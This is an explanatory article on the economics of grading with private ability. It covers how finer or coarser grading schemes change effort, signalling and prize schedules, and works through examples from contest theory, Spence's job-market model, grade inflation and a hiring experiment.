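# How informative grades change effort and disclosure when ability is private

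## Hidden ability, costly effort and grades

Economists who study grading ask how much a school, an examiner or a certifying body should publish about people's performance. The people being graded choose how hard to work, and they know their own ability better than the employers and colleges that will judge them by the grade. A change in the grading rule therefore changes behaviour as well as information. Economists study this problem using contest theory, in which people spend effort to win prizes, and signalling theory, in which people take costly actions to show what they are like.

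A class of ten students will take one exam. The teacher could publish every student's exact rank, letter grades (an A for the top two, a B for the next five and a C for the last three), or only who passed. Which rule makes the students work hardest?

An exact ranking gives every student a reason to overtake the next one, but a student with no hope of a top place may work harder for a broad grade within her reach. Moldovanu and Sela (2000), in *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests*, imagine an exam in which the best student gets an A and everyone else fails, and expect that most students would not bother to study. Dubey and Geanakoplos (2010), in *Grading exams*, conclude that students who care mainly about their class rank often work harder for letter grades than for exact scores. Goel (2025), in *Optimal grading contests*, finds that more detailed grades tend to raise effort when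 students of moderate ability are common and to lower it when they are rare.

### The vocabulary of grading

A *grading scheme* is a rule, announced in advance, that turns performances into published grades. One scheme is *finer*, or more informative, than another if it splits the other's grades into smaller groups; the other is then *coarser*. Exact ranks are finer than the letters in the example. A pass for the top seven students is coarser than the letters because it merges the A and B groups. A pass for the top five is neither finer nor coarser than the letters, because it splits the B group and merges three B students with the two A students.

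All of these are forms of *relative grading*, where the teacher grades participants by rank. Under *absolute grading*, the teacher compares each performance with a fixed standard, say 60 marks out of 100, so the whole class may pass. *Pooling* means giving the same grade to a range of ranks or performances. A common form is *lower censorship*, which pools everything below a cutoff and publishes everything above it exactly. Xiao (2024), in *Incentivizing Agents through Ratings*, gives the example of schools that release precise scores only above the passing grade.

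A person's ability is how easily they can produce performance. It is *private* when they know it but the grader and the market do not. Many ranking models represent ability with a *cost type* θ, the person's cost per unit of effort, which includes time and strain as well as money. A student with θ = 0.2 gives up 0.2 units of well-being for each unit of effort, and a student with θ = 0.8 gives up four times as much, so a lower θ means higher ability.

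Most of these models leave out luck. Moldovanu, Sela and Shi (2007), in *Contests for Status*, set performance equal to effort, so the student who works most always comes first. Dubey and Geanakoplos let luck affect the score, which is one reason their conclusions can differ from those of the ranking models.

### The order of moves

The teacher first announces the grading scheme and commits to it. Each student privately knows her own cost type. She also knows how common each type is in the population, but not her classmates' types. All students choose their effort at the same time, and the teacher then publishes the grades. Finally, an employer or college that sees nothing of a student's work except her grade rewards her according to what the grade implies.

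Commitment matters because students decide how hard to work based on the grade they expect to be published. If they suspected that the teacher would release the exact marks, they would work for the marks and ignore the letters. Xiao also lets each person choose whether to take the test, and the market sees a blank result for anyone who doesn't.

### Equilibrium in a class of two

A student's best effort depends on what her classmates do, but she cannot see their costs or their work. The models therefore use a *symmetric Bayes-Nash equilibrium*. It is symmetric because all students follow the same plan, which assigns an effort to every possible cost type, although their different costs lead them to different efforts. The plan is an equilibrium if no student, whatever her cost, can expect to gain by departing from it while the others follow it. "Bayes" means that each student weighs her rivals'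 possible costs by their probabilities.

Suppose there are two students, and every cost type between 0 and 1 is equally likely. First place is worth 10 more than second place. Goel (2022), in the working version of *Optimal grading contests*, gives the equilibrium for any number of students, and for this class it reduces to

effort = 10 × ln(1/θ),

where ln is the natural logarithm. To check it, let a student with cost θ work as hard as the plan prescribes for some other type t. She beats her rival whenever the rival's cost is above t, which happens with probability 1 − t. Her expected gain over a certain second place is

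10(1 − t) − 10θ ln(1/t).

The slope of this expression in t is −10 + 10θ/t, which is positive below t = θ and negative above it. The student therefore does best by choosing t = θ, the plan for her own type.

| Cost type θ | Effort | Chance of first place | Cost of the effort | Expected gain after cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 16.1 | 80% | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 50% | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 2.2 | 20% | 1.8 | 0.2 |

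If the middle student copied the ablest one, she would spend about 8 in effort for an expected prize of 8 and gain nothing. Copying the weakest would take less effort but leave her with about 0.9, which is below 1.5.

The example takes the gap of 10 as given. Goel points out that when the reward comes from an employer's opinion, there is a second equilibrium in which employers ignore grades and nobody works for good ones. Grades then carry no information about ability, so employers are right to ignore them. Goel sets this case aside by assuming that the market expects people with lower costs to work harder.

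### Why abler students work more

The two-student class shows why that expectation is well founded. Raising effort from 6.9 to 16.1 units increases a student's chance of first place by 30 percentage points, which is worth 3. The extra effort costs about 4.6 to the student with θ = 0.5 and about 1.8 to the student with θ = 0.2, so only the student with θ = 0.2 makes it.

Economists call the underlying condition the *single-crossing property*: for any given increase in effort, an abler person needs a smaller reward to be willing to make it. The name comes from a diagram. For each of two students, draw the combinations of effort and reward that leave her equally well off. The less able student's curve is steeper everywhere, so the two curves can cross only once. (Goel uses the same phrase for a different fact, about effort curves under two sets of prizes.)

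A short argument shows that effort cannot fall as ability rises. Let θ₁ be lower than θ₂, let x₁ and x₂ be the efforts that the two students choose, and let R(x) be the reward that a student can expect from effort x. Neither student prefers the other's choice, so

R(x₁) − θ₁x₁ ≥ R(x₂) − θ₁x₂ and R(x₂) − θ₂x₂ ≥ R(x₁) − θ₂x₁.

Adding the two lines removes the rewards and leaves (θ₂ − θ₁)(x₁ − x₂) ≥ 0. Since θ₂ is larger than θ₁, x₁ must be at least as large as x₂. The grading scheme appears only through R, so the result holds for ranks, letters and pass marks. The two efforts may still be equal, and a coarse scheme may give both students the same grade. In *Labels*, Whitmeyer (2026) proves the matching result for grades, that in any equilibrium of his model an abler person's label is at least as good as a less able person's.

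### Spence's job market

The idea that costly effort can reveal ability goes back to Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In his example, one group of workers produces 1 for an employer and another produces 2. The employer cannot tell them apart when hiring, but can see how much education each applicant has. Education does not affect what anyone produces, and an amount y of it costs the less productive workers y and the more productive workers y/2.

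Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else. Workers then have no reason to choose any amount other than zero or y*. The less productive workers choose zero if 1 > 2 − y*, so y* must be above 1. The more productive workers choose y* if 2 − y*/2 > 1, so y* must be below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers perfectly and confirms the employer's belief that educated applicants are more productive.

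Without a difference in cost, sorting fails because both groups respond to any wage offer in the same way. The relevant ability also depends on the job, and Spence notes that a characteristic may work as a signal for some kinds of work but not others. A cost difference is not enough by itself. If education were available only in blocks of one or three units, one unit would be too little to keep the less productive workers out, and three would be more than the more productive workers would choose to get. People who set grade boundaries face the same constraint, because a pass mark can't separate students if everyone meets it or no one attempts it.

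Signalling can also leave everyone worse off. If the two groups are equally large and nobody signals, the employer pays everyone the average, 1.5. With signalling, the less productive workers get 1, and the more productive workers keep less than 1.5 after education costs. The more productive workers can gain if they are scarce. When they make up a fifth of the population, the wage without signalling is 1.2, and a threshold of 1.1 leaves them with 1.45, while the less productive workers lose 0.2 each.

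### More effort, better information or higher welfare

If the education threshold in Spence's model rises from 1.1 to 1.9, the more productive workers acquire more education, but the employer learns the same information as before. Welfare falls because those workers' net payoff drops from 1.45 to 1.05. Whether one grading scheme is better than another therefore depends on what the designer wants.

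Much of the theory assumes that the designer's aim is to raise effort. Goel, for example, looks for the scheme that maximizes the expected effort of a randomly drawn participant, which is the usual meaning of *effort-maximizing*. Xiao's designer similarly wants to maximize the expected quality of work, which suits a school that both trains and sorts its students.

Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018) show in *Coarse Grades* that a certifier can leave the public better informed by reporting coarse grades instead of exact scores, because coarse grades lead more people of middling quality to apply.

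Welfare depends on whose gains and losses count. Whitmeyer measures it as the value of the information to the person who receives it, minus the cost of the effort. Krishna, Lychagin and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto Improvements in the Contest for College Admissions*, ask when pooling ranks on an admissions test can make some students better off and none worse off.

In simple models, the cost of effort is large relative to the reward. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (Frankel and Kartik, 2026) works through the textbook case in which a person of type θ, here a measure of ability, gains θ from having her type recognized and bears a cost of a/θ for an action a. In equilibrium she chooses a = θ²/2, which costs her θ/2, half of what recognition is worth. The fraction is the same in the two-student class, where each student, before learning her cost, expects to gain 5 from the chance of first place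 and to bear an effort cost of 2.5. Frankel and Kartik also show that when costs take a multiplicative form such as a/θ, a harder test leaves the wasted share unchanged, because people do less of the action and their total cost stays the same. These figures count effort purely as a loss, so they overstate the waste wherever studying teaches something useful.

The equilibrium depends on the scheme and the students, not on the designer's purpose. Moldovanu and Sela note that a designer who wanted as little effort as possible, as with wasteful lobbying, could use the same calculation.

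### Which way ability runs

Papers in this field index people in opposite directions, and two of the same authors changed direction between one paper and another.

| Model | Cost of effort | Abler people have | A rising density means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goel | θx | a low θ | mostly less able people |
| Moldovanu and Sela | c times a function of effort | a low c | mostly less able people |
| Moldovanu and colleagues | e/a | a high a | mostly able people |
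| Xiao | a function of quality, divided by θ | a high θ | mostly able people |

The *density* in the last column describes how common each type is. A theorem that assumes an increasing density therefore applies to a weak class in Goel's model and a strong one in Xiao's, even though θ denotes the type in both.

Converting costs into abilities also stretches the scale, so reversing the words is not always enough. Suppose costs lie between 0.5 and 1, all equally common, and define ability as one divided by cost. Ability then runs from 1 to 2, and people near 1 are four times as common as people near 2. The same class has a flat density over cost but a steeply falling density over ability. A condition on the distribution therefore has to be explained in terms of people, with a clear indication of whether it applies to costs or abilities.

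## Where a grade gets its value

In the class of two, first place was worth 10 more than second, but the example left out who provides the 10. The source of the reward determines what happens to it when a teacher merges or splits grades.

### Four sources of value

An employer may value a grade as evidence of *fixed ability*, which the student had before the course began. A bank that hires classics graduates because they are quick, and has no use for their Latin, pays for fixed ability. A hospital that hires newly qualified nurses pays mostly for *acquired skill*, which the students gained by working for the grade. In the model in *Implicit Incentive Provision with Misspecified Learning* (2025), the market pays a student for her innate ability plus a fraction δ of what her studying produced. The bank's δ is close to 0 and the hospital's is close to 1. Xiao's market pays for the quality that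 people choose to produce, so his model is closer to the hospital case.

A grade can also have value for two reasons that don't depend on what an employer infers from it. Students may care about rank for its own sake, as in the model by Moldovanu and colleagues. Or someone may fix the reward in advance, like a donor who promises $1,000 to the top student, however able she turns out to be.

Suppose everyone in the class works harder but their ranking stays the same. The bank learns nothing new about who is quick, so it pays the same wages as before. The hospital gets better nurses and, if it knows this, pays them more. The pride of coming first and the donor's $1,000 prize don't change. The donor can double the prize or split it between two students whenever she likes. A teacher whose students want to work at the bank can't set their reward directly, because she controls only what the bank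 learns.

### What a group of ranks is worth

Goel studies the bank's case. Let w(θ) be the wage that an employer would offer someone whose cost type θ it knew. The wage falls as θ rises, since a high θ means low ability. The employer sees only the grade, so Goel assumes that

value of a grade = expected w(θ), given that the person's rank is one of those the grade covers.

Take three students whose cost types are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and let w(θ) = 100(1 − θ). On average, the best of the three has a cost type of 1/4, the middle one 1/2 and the last one 3/4. If the teacher publishes exact ranks, first place is therefore worth 75, second place 50 and third place 25.

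If the teacher gives the second and third students the same grade, an employer who meets one of them knows that she came second or third. Both are equally likely because the group contains one student of each rank, so the grade is worth half of 50 plus half of 25, or 37.5. More generally, if a grade covers m ranks, its holder has a 1/m chance of occupying each of them, so the grade is worth the average of what those ranks would be worth separately. Multiplying that average by the m students in the group gives the original sum, so pooling moves value between members of the group without changing the total.

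To value a shared grade, the employer has to average wages rather than abilities. If the wage were 100(1 − θ)², the three ranks would be worth 60, 30 and 10, and a grade shared by the lower two would be worth their average, 20. An employer who first averaged the two students' abilities and then calculated the wage from that average would offer only 14.

### Comparing prize schedules

A *prize schedule* lists what each rank is worth to the person who gets it. The three-student class has four possible schedules:

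| Scheme | First | Second | Third | Top rank alone | Top two together | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ranking | 75 | 50 | 25 | 75 | 125 | 150 |
| One grade for the top student, another for the rest | 75 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 75 | 112.5 | 150 |
| One grade for the top two, another for the last | 62.5 | 62.5 | 25 | 62.5 | 125 | 150 |
| Same grade for all | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 150 |

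One schedule is *more competitive* than another, or *majorizes* it, if both have the same total and the first schedule's running totals, counted from the top, are never smaller and at least once larger. The full ranking majorizes the other three schedules, and both two-grade schemes majorize the single grade. Neither two-grade scheme majorizes the other, because singling out the top student gives a larger first prize (75 against 62.5) but a smaller total for the top two (112.5 against 125).

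Finer schemes always give more competitive schedules when grades get their value this way. At the boundary between two grades, the running total equals that of the full ranking, because the students above the boundary together receive what their separate ranks are worth. Inside a group it is lower, because the better-ranked members receive only the group's average. Splitting a group adds a boundary, which raises the running total there without lowering it anywhere else. In the published version of his paper, Goel describes the result as greater inequality across prizes.

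The full ranking is thus the most competitive schedule that grades can produce. First place in this class is worth at most 75, the expected wage of the best of three students, although a donor with 150 to give away could offer all of it to the winner. But more competition doesn't always bring more effort, because a gap between two prizes motivates some students and discourages others.

### When employers ignore grades

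The class of three also has an equilibrium in which employers ignore grades and nobody works. Every student earns the average wage of 50. All three tie at zero effort, so the teacher draws lots for the ranks. If one student worked, she would certainly come first, but her effort would gain her nothing because she would still earn 50.

Experience would not correct the employers' beliefs. Under relative grading, someone always comes first, so employers would hire top-ranked students every year and find them no better than the others. Under a pass mark, nobody would pass, so employers would never learn what a passing student was like.

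Students as a group do better in this equilibrium because their wages still add up to 150 and none of them bears an effort cost. Under a believed full ranking, the average effort cost in this class is 12.5.

But this equilibrium no longer holds if the school adds even a small medal for first place, because students then have a reason to compete, and the abler ones work more. First place is then evidence of ability, and employers who understand this pay more for it. Most schools attach some honour to good grades, so Goel's decision to set this equilibrium aside is reasonable.

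### When employers cannot see the grading rule

An employer can average over the ranks in a group only if it knows which ranks the grade covers. *Optimal Grading* (Zubrickas, 2015) compares employers who know the grading rule with employers who don't. In the model, a teacher wants her students to learn as much as possible and cares about their grades only because they affect learning. The students care only about the ability that a grade signals. The teacher uses absolute grading, setting the exam score that each grade requires.

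If employers can see the grading rule, a grade is worth the average ability of the students who get it, much as in Goel's model. A teacher who gives out more A's makes each one worth less. Zubrickas shows that the teacher will choose a separate grade for every level of ability, provided that the burden of learning doesn't rise too steeply and that, within any range of ability, abler students are at least as common as less able ones.

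If employers can't see the grading rule, they rely on a general idea of what an A means. No single teacher can change that idea, so she can give more A's without lowering their value. If she offers students of some middling ability a better grade, they will accept a harder exam in return, and the gain depends on how able and how numerous they are. But abler students could now settle for the same offer, so she has to make their exam easier to keep them working for the top grade. That loss depends on how many abler students there are. Near the top of the class there are hardly any, so the gain exceeds the loss, and the teacher gives the highest grade to a whole band of students.

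Zubrickas works through an example of a class with abilities spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, where a score of x takes effort equal to x²/2 divided by the student's ability. The top grade should go to everyone with an ability of at least 0.75, the point at which the gain and the loss are equal, so three quarters of the class get it. His formulas give an average score of 1.02, compared with 0.84 when employers see the rule and every ability gets its own grade. The ablest student scores 1.10 instead of 1.41, but the less able students do enough extra work to outweigh this.

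The gain does not last, because employers eventually notice who holds the top grade. Zubrickas assumes that they value each grade at the average ability of the people who received it in the previous period. In the second period the top grade signals an ability of 1.125, down from 1.5. Each teacher is still too small to affect the grade's reputation, and each responds by giving it to more students. By the third period only two grades are left, and 88 percent of students get the higher one. In the end everyone receives the same grade. Students still do some work, because employers assume that anyone who leaves the class has the lowest ability, but the average score falls to 0.71, below the 0.84 the same teachers would get if employers could see their grading rules.

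The model thus produces *grade compression*, where most students share a few high grades, and *grade inflation*, where high grades become more common although students are no better. The slide can also stop early. In a class where able students outnumber less able ones, one possible end point has five grades, with about four fifths of the class in the top one.

The model also predicts more lenient grading in weaker classes, where more of the possible extra effort comes from students of low ability. Zubrickas cites studies at the University of California, Riverside, Dartmouth College and Duke University in which professors in fields with abler students graded more strictly. He also cites evidence that the study time of full-time American students fell from 40 to 27 hours a week between 1961 and 2003, while average grades rose. These patterns fit the model, but they have other possible explanations.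 Universities that compete for students may lower their standards, and professors may grade generously to avoid complaints.

If employers can't see the grading rule, a university can publish the distribution of grades or require teachers to grade on a curve, which fixes the share of students who get each grade. An employer who knows the curve can calculate the averages in Goel's model.

### A hiring experiment with known grading rules

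Professionals who evaluate grades do not always adjust for generous grading. *Inflated Applicants*, a 2013 study of admissions decisions, found that applicants were 31 percent more likely to move up a category, from rejection to the waiting list or from the waiting list to admission, if their school's average grade was one standard deviation (only 0.17 grade points) higher. However, the admissions staff may not have known the averages at other schools, and a high average may partly reflect better students.

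Pu, Abel and Carpenter (2026) ruled out both explanations in *Grade Inflation and the Interpretation of Labor Market Signals* by telling employers the grading rules and holding the candidates constant. They gave a 20-question maths test to 200 American students and recent graduates, who also reported their maths scores (from 200 to 800) on the SAT, a college entrance test. The researchers sorted the test results into nine groups and chose one man and one woman from each as the 18 candidates.

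They then recruited 926 people online, roughly representative of the US population, to act as hiring managers. About half had hiring experience. Each manager saw nine candidates, knowing only their gender and letter grade. The researchers randomly assigned the managers to one of three grading schemes: nine grades from C– to A+, three grades from B– to B+, or three grades from A– to A+. All managers knew that the three schemes covered the same candidates and that each grade went to about the same number of people. The top third of candidates therefore got a B+ in one three-grade scheme and an A+ in the other.

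The managers first estimated each candidate's test score from the grade. They then offered a wage in SAT points, and their expected bonus was highest if the offer matched their estimate of the candidate's SAT score. Pu and colleagues measured how much of each offer came from the manager's prior belief about the candidates and how much from the score the manager inferred from the grade.

| Scheme | Weight on prior belief | Weight on grade | Wage change, top third | Wage change, bottom third |
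|---|---|---|---|---|
| C– to A+ | 7% | 92% | (baseline) | (baseline) |
| B– to B+ | 42% | 57% | −39 | +51 |
| A– to A+ | 28% | 73% | −18 | +63 |

Managers relied more on their prior beliefs when the grades were coarser, as theory predicts, but the shift was larger than the theory can easily explain. The test predicted SAT scores only loosely, with a correlation of 0.54, and managers knew this. In the researchers' benchmark for near-rational managers, prior beliefs get about 75 percent of the weight under all three grading schemes, and coarser grades raise that figure by less than one percentage point. The real managers gave detailed grades far too much weight and reacted far more strongly when the detail was removed. Coarser grades also made their offers less accurate, raising the average error from 22 percent of the average wage under nine grades to about 23.5 percent under three.

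Stereotypes have more influence when managers rely more on their prior beliefs. For each point by which a manager expected men to outscore women, the wage gap in favour of men grew by 0.32 points under nine grades and by 0.64 points under the inflated scheme. Some managers favoured women and others favoured men, and the overall gender gap did not change significantly.

### What overvalued A's do to the averages

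The managers understood that the A's were inflated. When asked where the grade boundaries were, they gave almost the same answers for both three-grade schemes. Yet they rated the same candidates more highly when they had A's instead of B's, as if the A's came from a stronger group. Average wage offers were 12 to 14 SAT points (about 2 percent) higher under the A scheme than under either of the others. The managers also gave the A's more weight in setting wages, although they were no more confident about what the A's meant.

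These results allow a direct test of the averaging rule. If managers averaged correctly, a B+ that covers the top third would be worth the mean of the three A grades that divide the same third in the nine-grade scheme. The managers' estimates of candidates' test scores, in percent, were as follows:

| Candidates | Mean over the three separate grades | One grade, labelled B | One grade, labelled A |
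|---|---|---|---|
| Top third | 90.5 | 85.5 | 90.2 |
| Middle third | 78.9 | 76.0 | 80.3 |
| Bottom third | 65.6 | 67.7 | 72.1 |
| All | 78.4 | 76.4 | 80.9 |

By Goel's calculation, merging grades should have left the top and bottom thirds about 25 points apart, but under both coarse schemes the managers put them only about 18 points apart. Coarse grading therefore made rewards more equal than the calculation implies, which strengthens his conclusion that finer schemes have more unequal prizes.

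The assumption that total wages stay constant fails. The average wage stayed close to its nine-grade level with B labels but rose with A labels. In the class of three, a 2 percent error would raise the total from 150 to 153. Majorization applies only to schedules with equal totals, so it can no longer be used to compare a full ranking with a coarse scheme that has inflated labels. A school could make its grades less informative and still raise its graduates' average wage, at the employers' expense.

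It is unclear how long that advantage would last, because the managers received no feedback during the experiment, whereas real employers see how their recruits perform. Pu and colleagues cite studies of grading reforms in which inflated grades raised earnings at first, but the effect faded as employers learned what workers could do.

The error matters less for effort. Pu and colleagues paid the candidates a fixed amount for the test, so the experiment doesn't measure how hard people would work under each scheme. But in Goel's model, effort depends on the gaps between prizes, which don't change when every grade gets an equal bonus. Replacing B's with A's raised the estimated scores by four to five points in every third of the class. It raised wages by the equivalent of about 21 SAT points at the top and 12 at the bottom, which widened the gap by only 9.

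## How gaps between prizes change effort

Splitting a grade widens some gaps between prizes and narrows others. In the class of three, separating the second and third students creates a gap of 25 between them but cuts the gap between first and second from 37.5 to 25. The effect on total effort depends on how strongly each gap motivates each kind of student and how common each kind is. Goel derives a formula for any number of people and any list of ranked prizes. He builds on the equilibrium of Moldovanu and Sela, who assumed that nobody's cost of effort comes close to zero.

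### Deriving the effort plan

Suppose n people compete for prizes v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ … ≥ vₙ. Someone with cost type θ who puts in effort x and finishes in place j gets vⱼ − θx. Cost types lie between 0 and 1, and F(θ) is the share of the population with a cost type below θ, in other words the share that is abler than she is. The derivation needs three more pieces of notation:

- pᵢ(t) is a person's chance of finishing in place i if each rival beats her with probability t. Exactly i − 1 of her n − 1 rivals must beat her, so pᵢ(t) = (n−1 choose i−1) tⁱ⁻¹(1 − t)ⁿ⁻ⁱ.
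- pᵢ′(t) is the slope of that chance, which shows how it changes as rivals become more likely to beat her.
- F⁻¹(t) is the cost type of the person at position t, meaning that a share t of the population is abler. F⁻¹(0.1), for example, is the cost type at the edge of the ablest tenth.

Let everyone follow a plan g that assigns more effort to abler people. If a person with cost type θ works as hard as the plan prescribes for type s, she can expect

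Σ vᵢ pᵢ(F(s)) − θ g(s),

where Σ adds up the terms for all n prizes. At her best choice of s, a small change gains her nothing, so the slope of this expression is zero:

Σ vᵢ pᵢ′(F(s)) f(s) − θ g′(s) = 0,

where f is the density of cost types. In equilibrium her best choice must be the plan for her own type. Setting s = θ gives

g′(θ) = Σ vᵢ pᵢ′(F(θ)) f(θ) / θ.

This equation fixes the slope of the plan, and one known point then fixes its level. A person with θ = 1 is certain to come last, so she does no work and g(1) = 0. Adding up the slopes from θ to 1, and replacing each cost type by its position t, gives

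g(θ) = Σ vᵢ mᵢ(θ), with mᵢ(θ) = −∫ pᵢ′(t) / F⁻¹(t) dt, where t runs from F(θ) to 1.

The number mᵢ(θ) is the extra effort that a person of type θ makes when prize i rises by one unit. For two students with evenly spread costs, m₁ is ln(1/θ) and m₂ is −ln(1/θ), which gives the earlier formula, 10 × ln(1/θ).

As in the class of two, choosing s = θ maximizes her payoff, because her payoff changes with s at the rate (s − θ)g′(s), which is positive when s is below θ and negative when s is above it.

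The integral covers every position from the bottom of the population up to the person's own. Effort builds up from the least able, because when one person works harder, everyone more able has to work harder to stay ahead.

### Every gap motivates, but prizes share gaps

Adding the same amount to every prize changes nobody's effort, because the mᵢ add up to zero. Only the gaps matter. For three people, the formula becomes

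effort = (v₁ − v₂) × m₁(θ) + (v₂ − v₃) × [m₁(θ) + m₂(θ)].

Both multipliers are positive for everyone except the person with θ = 1, who never works. Harder work always improves the chances of coming first and of avoiding last place. Widening one gap while the others stay the same therefore makes everyone except that person work harder.

Raising the first prize makes everyone work harder, because it widens the top gap and leaves the others unchanged. Raising the last prize narrows the bottom gap, so everyone works less. Raising a middle prize widens the gap below it and narrows the gap above.

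Take a class of three in which F(θ) = θ². Only a quarter of its students have a cost type below 0.5, so less able students are common. The formula gives these changes in effort when one prize rises by one unit:

| Cost type θ | First prize | Second prize | Third prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +1.88 | −0.55 | −1.32 |
| 0.5 | +0.83 | +0.33 | −1.17 |
| 0.8 | +0.15 | +0.50 | −0.65 |

A bigger second prize makes weak students work more because they have a realistic chance of winning it. Strong students work less because they were working mainly to come first instead of second, and the gap between those prizes is now smaller. The effect changes sign at θ = 0.37, so the ablest 13 percent of the class work less and the other 87 percent work more.

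### The average effect of a prize

To find out what a prize does to the effort of a randomly drawn person, average mᵢ(θ) over the population. Position t enters the integral of everyone abler than the person at t, and those people make up a share t of the population. Each position therefore counts with weight t, and

average effect of prize i = −∫ pᵢ′(t) h(t) dt, with h(t) = t / F⁻¹(t) and t running from 0 to 1.

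A person at position t exerts 1/F⁻¹(t) units of effort for each extra unit of expected prize, and the people above her, a share t of the population, have to match the increase. The function h combines these two effects. Goel assumes that people with almost no cost of effort are not too common, because otherwise average effort could be infinite.

The chance of coming first falls steadily as t rises, so p₁′ is always negative and the first prize has a positive average effect. The chance of coming last rises steadily with t, so the last prize has a negative average effect. Both signs hold for any population.

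The chance of a middle place is zero at both ends of the range of t, so it rises with t and then falls by the same amount. If h is constant, the rise and fall cancel and a middle prize has no effect on average effort. This happens when costs are evenly spread, as in the earlier examples, and average effort is then v₁ − vₙ. A middle prize raises average effort if h is increasing, because the fall then gets more weight, and lowers it if h is decreasing.

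At the position of a person with cost type x, h equals F(x)/x, the average density of cost types between 0 and x. This average increases with x if higher cost types are always more common than lower ones. Middle prizes therefore raise average effort when most people are less able and lower it when most are able.

### Two classes of three

For three people and F(θ) = θᵖ, the integrals have exact solutions. The average effects are 2p²/[(3p − 1)(2p − 1)] for the first prize, 2p(p − 1)/[(3p − 1)(2p − 1)] for the second and −2p/(3p − 1) for the third. A high p means that less able people are common, and p must be above 1/2 for the averages to be finite. Compare the weak class above, with p = 2, and a strong class with p = 0.6, where two thirds of the students have a cost type below 0.5:

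| One more unit for | Weak class (p = 2) | Strong class (p = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| First prize | 8/15 (+0.53) | +4.5 |
| Second prize | 4/15 (+0.27) | −3.0 |
| Third prize | −12/15 (−0.80) | −1.5 |

The numbers are larger in the strong class because the same prize buys more effort from people with low costs.

In the strong class, when p is below 2/3, a spare unit of prize value is better given to the last student than to the middle one, because raising the second prize lowers average effort more than raising the third. Moving value from third place to second therefore lowers average effort, even though it gives students a reason to avoid coming last.

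Less able students respond to a larger second prize in much the same way in both classes. In the weak class, the 87 percent of students who work more add 0.37 units of effort on average, and in the strong class, the 74 percent who work more add 0.46. The difference between the classes comes from the most able students. Those who work less cut their effort by an average of 0.41 units in the weak class and 12.7 in the strong class.

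More than two thirds of the fall of 3 in the strong class comes from the 1.6 percent of its students whose cost type is below 0.001. In the model, these students put in extraordinary amounts of effort because their marginal cost of effort is very low and stays constant. Real students run out of hours, so the direction of this result is more credible than its size.

### Moving value between middle prizes

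With four or more people, a designer can also move value from one middle prize to another. Moving one unit from third place to second widens the gap between those places by two units. It also narrows the gaps between first and second and between third and fourth by one unit each. People respond according to the gap that matters most to them.

Suppose four people compete and F(θ) is again θ². If the designer moves 10 units from the third prize to the second, a person with θ = 0.1, who expects to compete for first place, works 6.1 units less. One with θ = 0.5 works 5.3 units more. One with θ = 0.9, whose main hope is to avoid coming last, works 3.0 units less. Effort falls among the ablest 5 percent, rises among the next 49 percent and falls among the remaining 46 percent.

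These changes nearly cancel, leaving an average gain of 0.57 units. In general, a unit moved from place j up to place i, where both are middle places, changes average effort by

∫ [pᵢ(t) − pⱼ(t)] h′(t) dt, with t running from 0 to 1.

The expression in brackets is positive for abler people, who are more likely to finish in the better place, and negative for less able people. Its positive and negative parts cancel, so the result depends on whether the slope of h is greater for abler or less able people. Moving value upward raises average effort if h is concave (its slope keeps falling) and lowers it if h is convex (its slope keeps rising).

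The shape of h is harder to describe in terms of people than whether it rises or falls, and Goel says he is not sure how to interpret the condition. In the two families of populations he offers as a guide, h is concave when moderately able people are common and convex when people are concentrated at one extreme of ability. With p = 0.6 and four competitors, h is convex, and moving 10 units from third place to second lowers average effort by 32 units.

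### One big prize is best for a fixed budget

In 1902 Francis Galton asked how to divide £100 between the winner of a competition and the runner-up. He suggested a ratio of three to one but did not specify the organizer's goal. Moldovanu and Sela study the question for an organizer who wants to maximize total effort. In their model, a person's cost of effort is her cost type multiplied by a function of effort that everyone shares. If that function is linear or concave, so that each further unit of effort costs no more than the last, the winner should get all the prize money, whatever the distribution of ability.

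In the weak class of three, increasing the first prize raises average effort twice as much as an equal increase in the second prize. The table of individual responses shows that 62 percent of the students respond more to the second prize, but these are the less able students, who add little effort in either case.

Widening the gap between first and second prize by one unit costs one unit of money. Widening the gap between second and third prize by one unit costs two, because first prize must rise with second to keep the top gap unchanged. In the weak class, the lower gap therefore yields more effort per unit of widening (0.80 against 0.53) but less per unit of money (0.40 against 0.53).

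The general proof compares the first prize with prize i by writing the difference in their average effects as

∫ t[pᵢ′(t) − p₁′(t)] / F⁻¹(t) dt, with t running from 0 to 1.

For a middle prize, the part of the difference without F⁻¹(t) is positive for abler people, negative for less able people and zero in total. Dividing by the cost type gives more weight to abler people, so the difference is positive for any distribution of types. The last prize also does worse, because its average effect is negative.

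The single prize comes first in every population, but the order of the other schedules can vary. The schedules below divide 150 among three people, and each is less competitive than the one above it:

| Prizes | Average effort, weak class | Average effort, strong class |
|---|---|---|
| 150, 0, 0 | 80.0 | 675.0 |
| 75, 75, 0 | 60.0 | 112.5 |
| 75, 50, 25 | 33.3 | 150.0 |
| 75, 37.5, 37.5 | 20.0 | 168.8 |
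| 50, 50, 50 | 0 | 0 |

Effort falls at every step in the weak class, while in the strong class it falls, rises twice and then falls to zero. The single large prize produces the most effort in both classes, but when the first prize is fixed at 75, the strong class works hardest if the other two people share the rest equally.

A school whose grades get their value from employers can't choose to offer a single large prize, as a donor can. The advantage of such a prize therefore doesn't settle how a school should grade.

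### When everyone has the same ability

Fang, Noe and Strack (2020), in *Turning Up the Heat*, reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that making prizes more unequal always discourages effort. They add that softer grading curves can raise output. In their model, contestants are equally able and know it, and the cost of effort is convex, meaning that each further unit of effort is more burdensome than the last.

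If people of equal ability all chose the same fixed effort, they would tie, and anyone could win outright by working slightly harder. In equilibrium they therefore choose their effort at random from a range. They must be indifferent between all efforts in that range, including zero, which brings last place. If last place gets no prize, the expected prize from each effort must equal the cost of that effort. The average cost of effort is then the prize budget divided by the number of people, however the organizer splits the budget among the places above last.

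Unequal prizes can only change how that cost is distributed. Under a single prize, people sometimes work extremely hard and often hardly at all. Suppose three equally able people compete for 150:

| Cost of effort x | Average effort, one prize of 150 | Average effort, two prizes of 75 |
|---|---|---|
| √x (concave) | 4,500 | 3,000 |
| x (linear) | 50 | 50 |
| x² (convex) | 6.1 | 6.8 |
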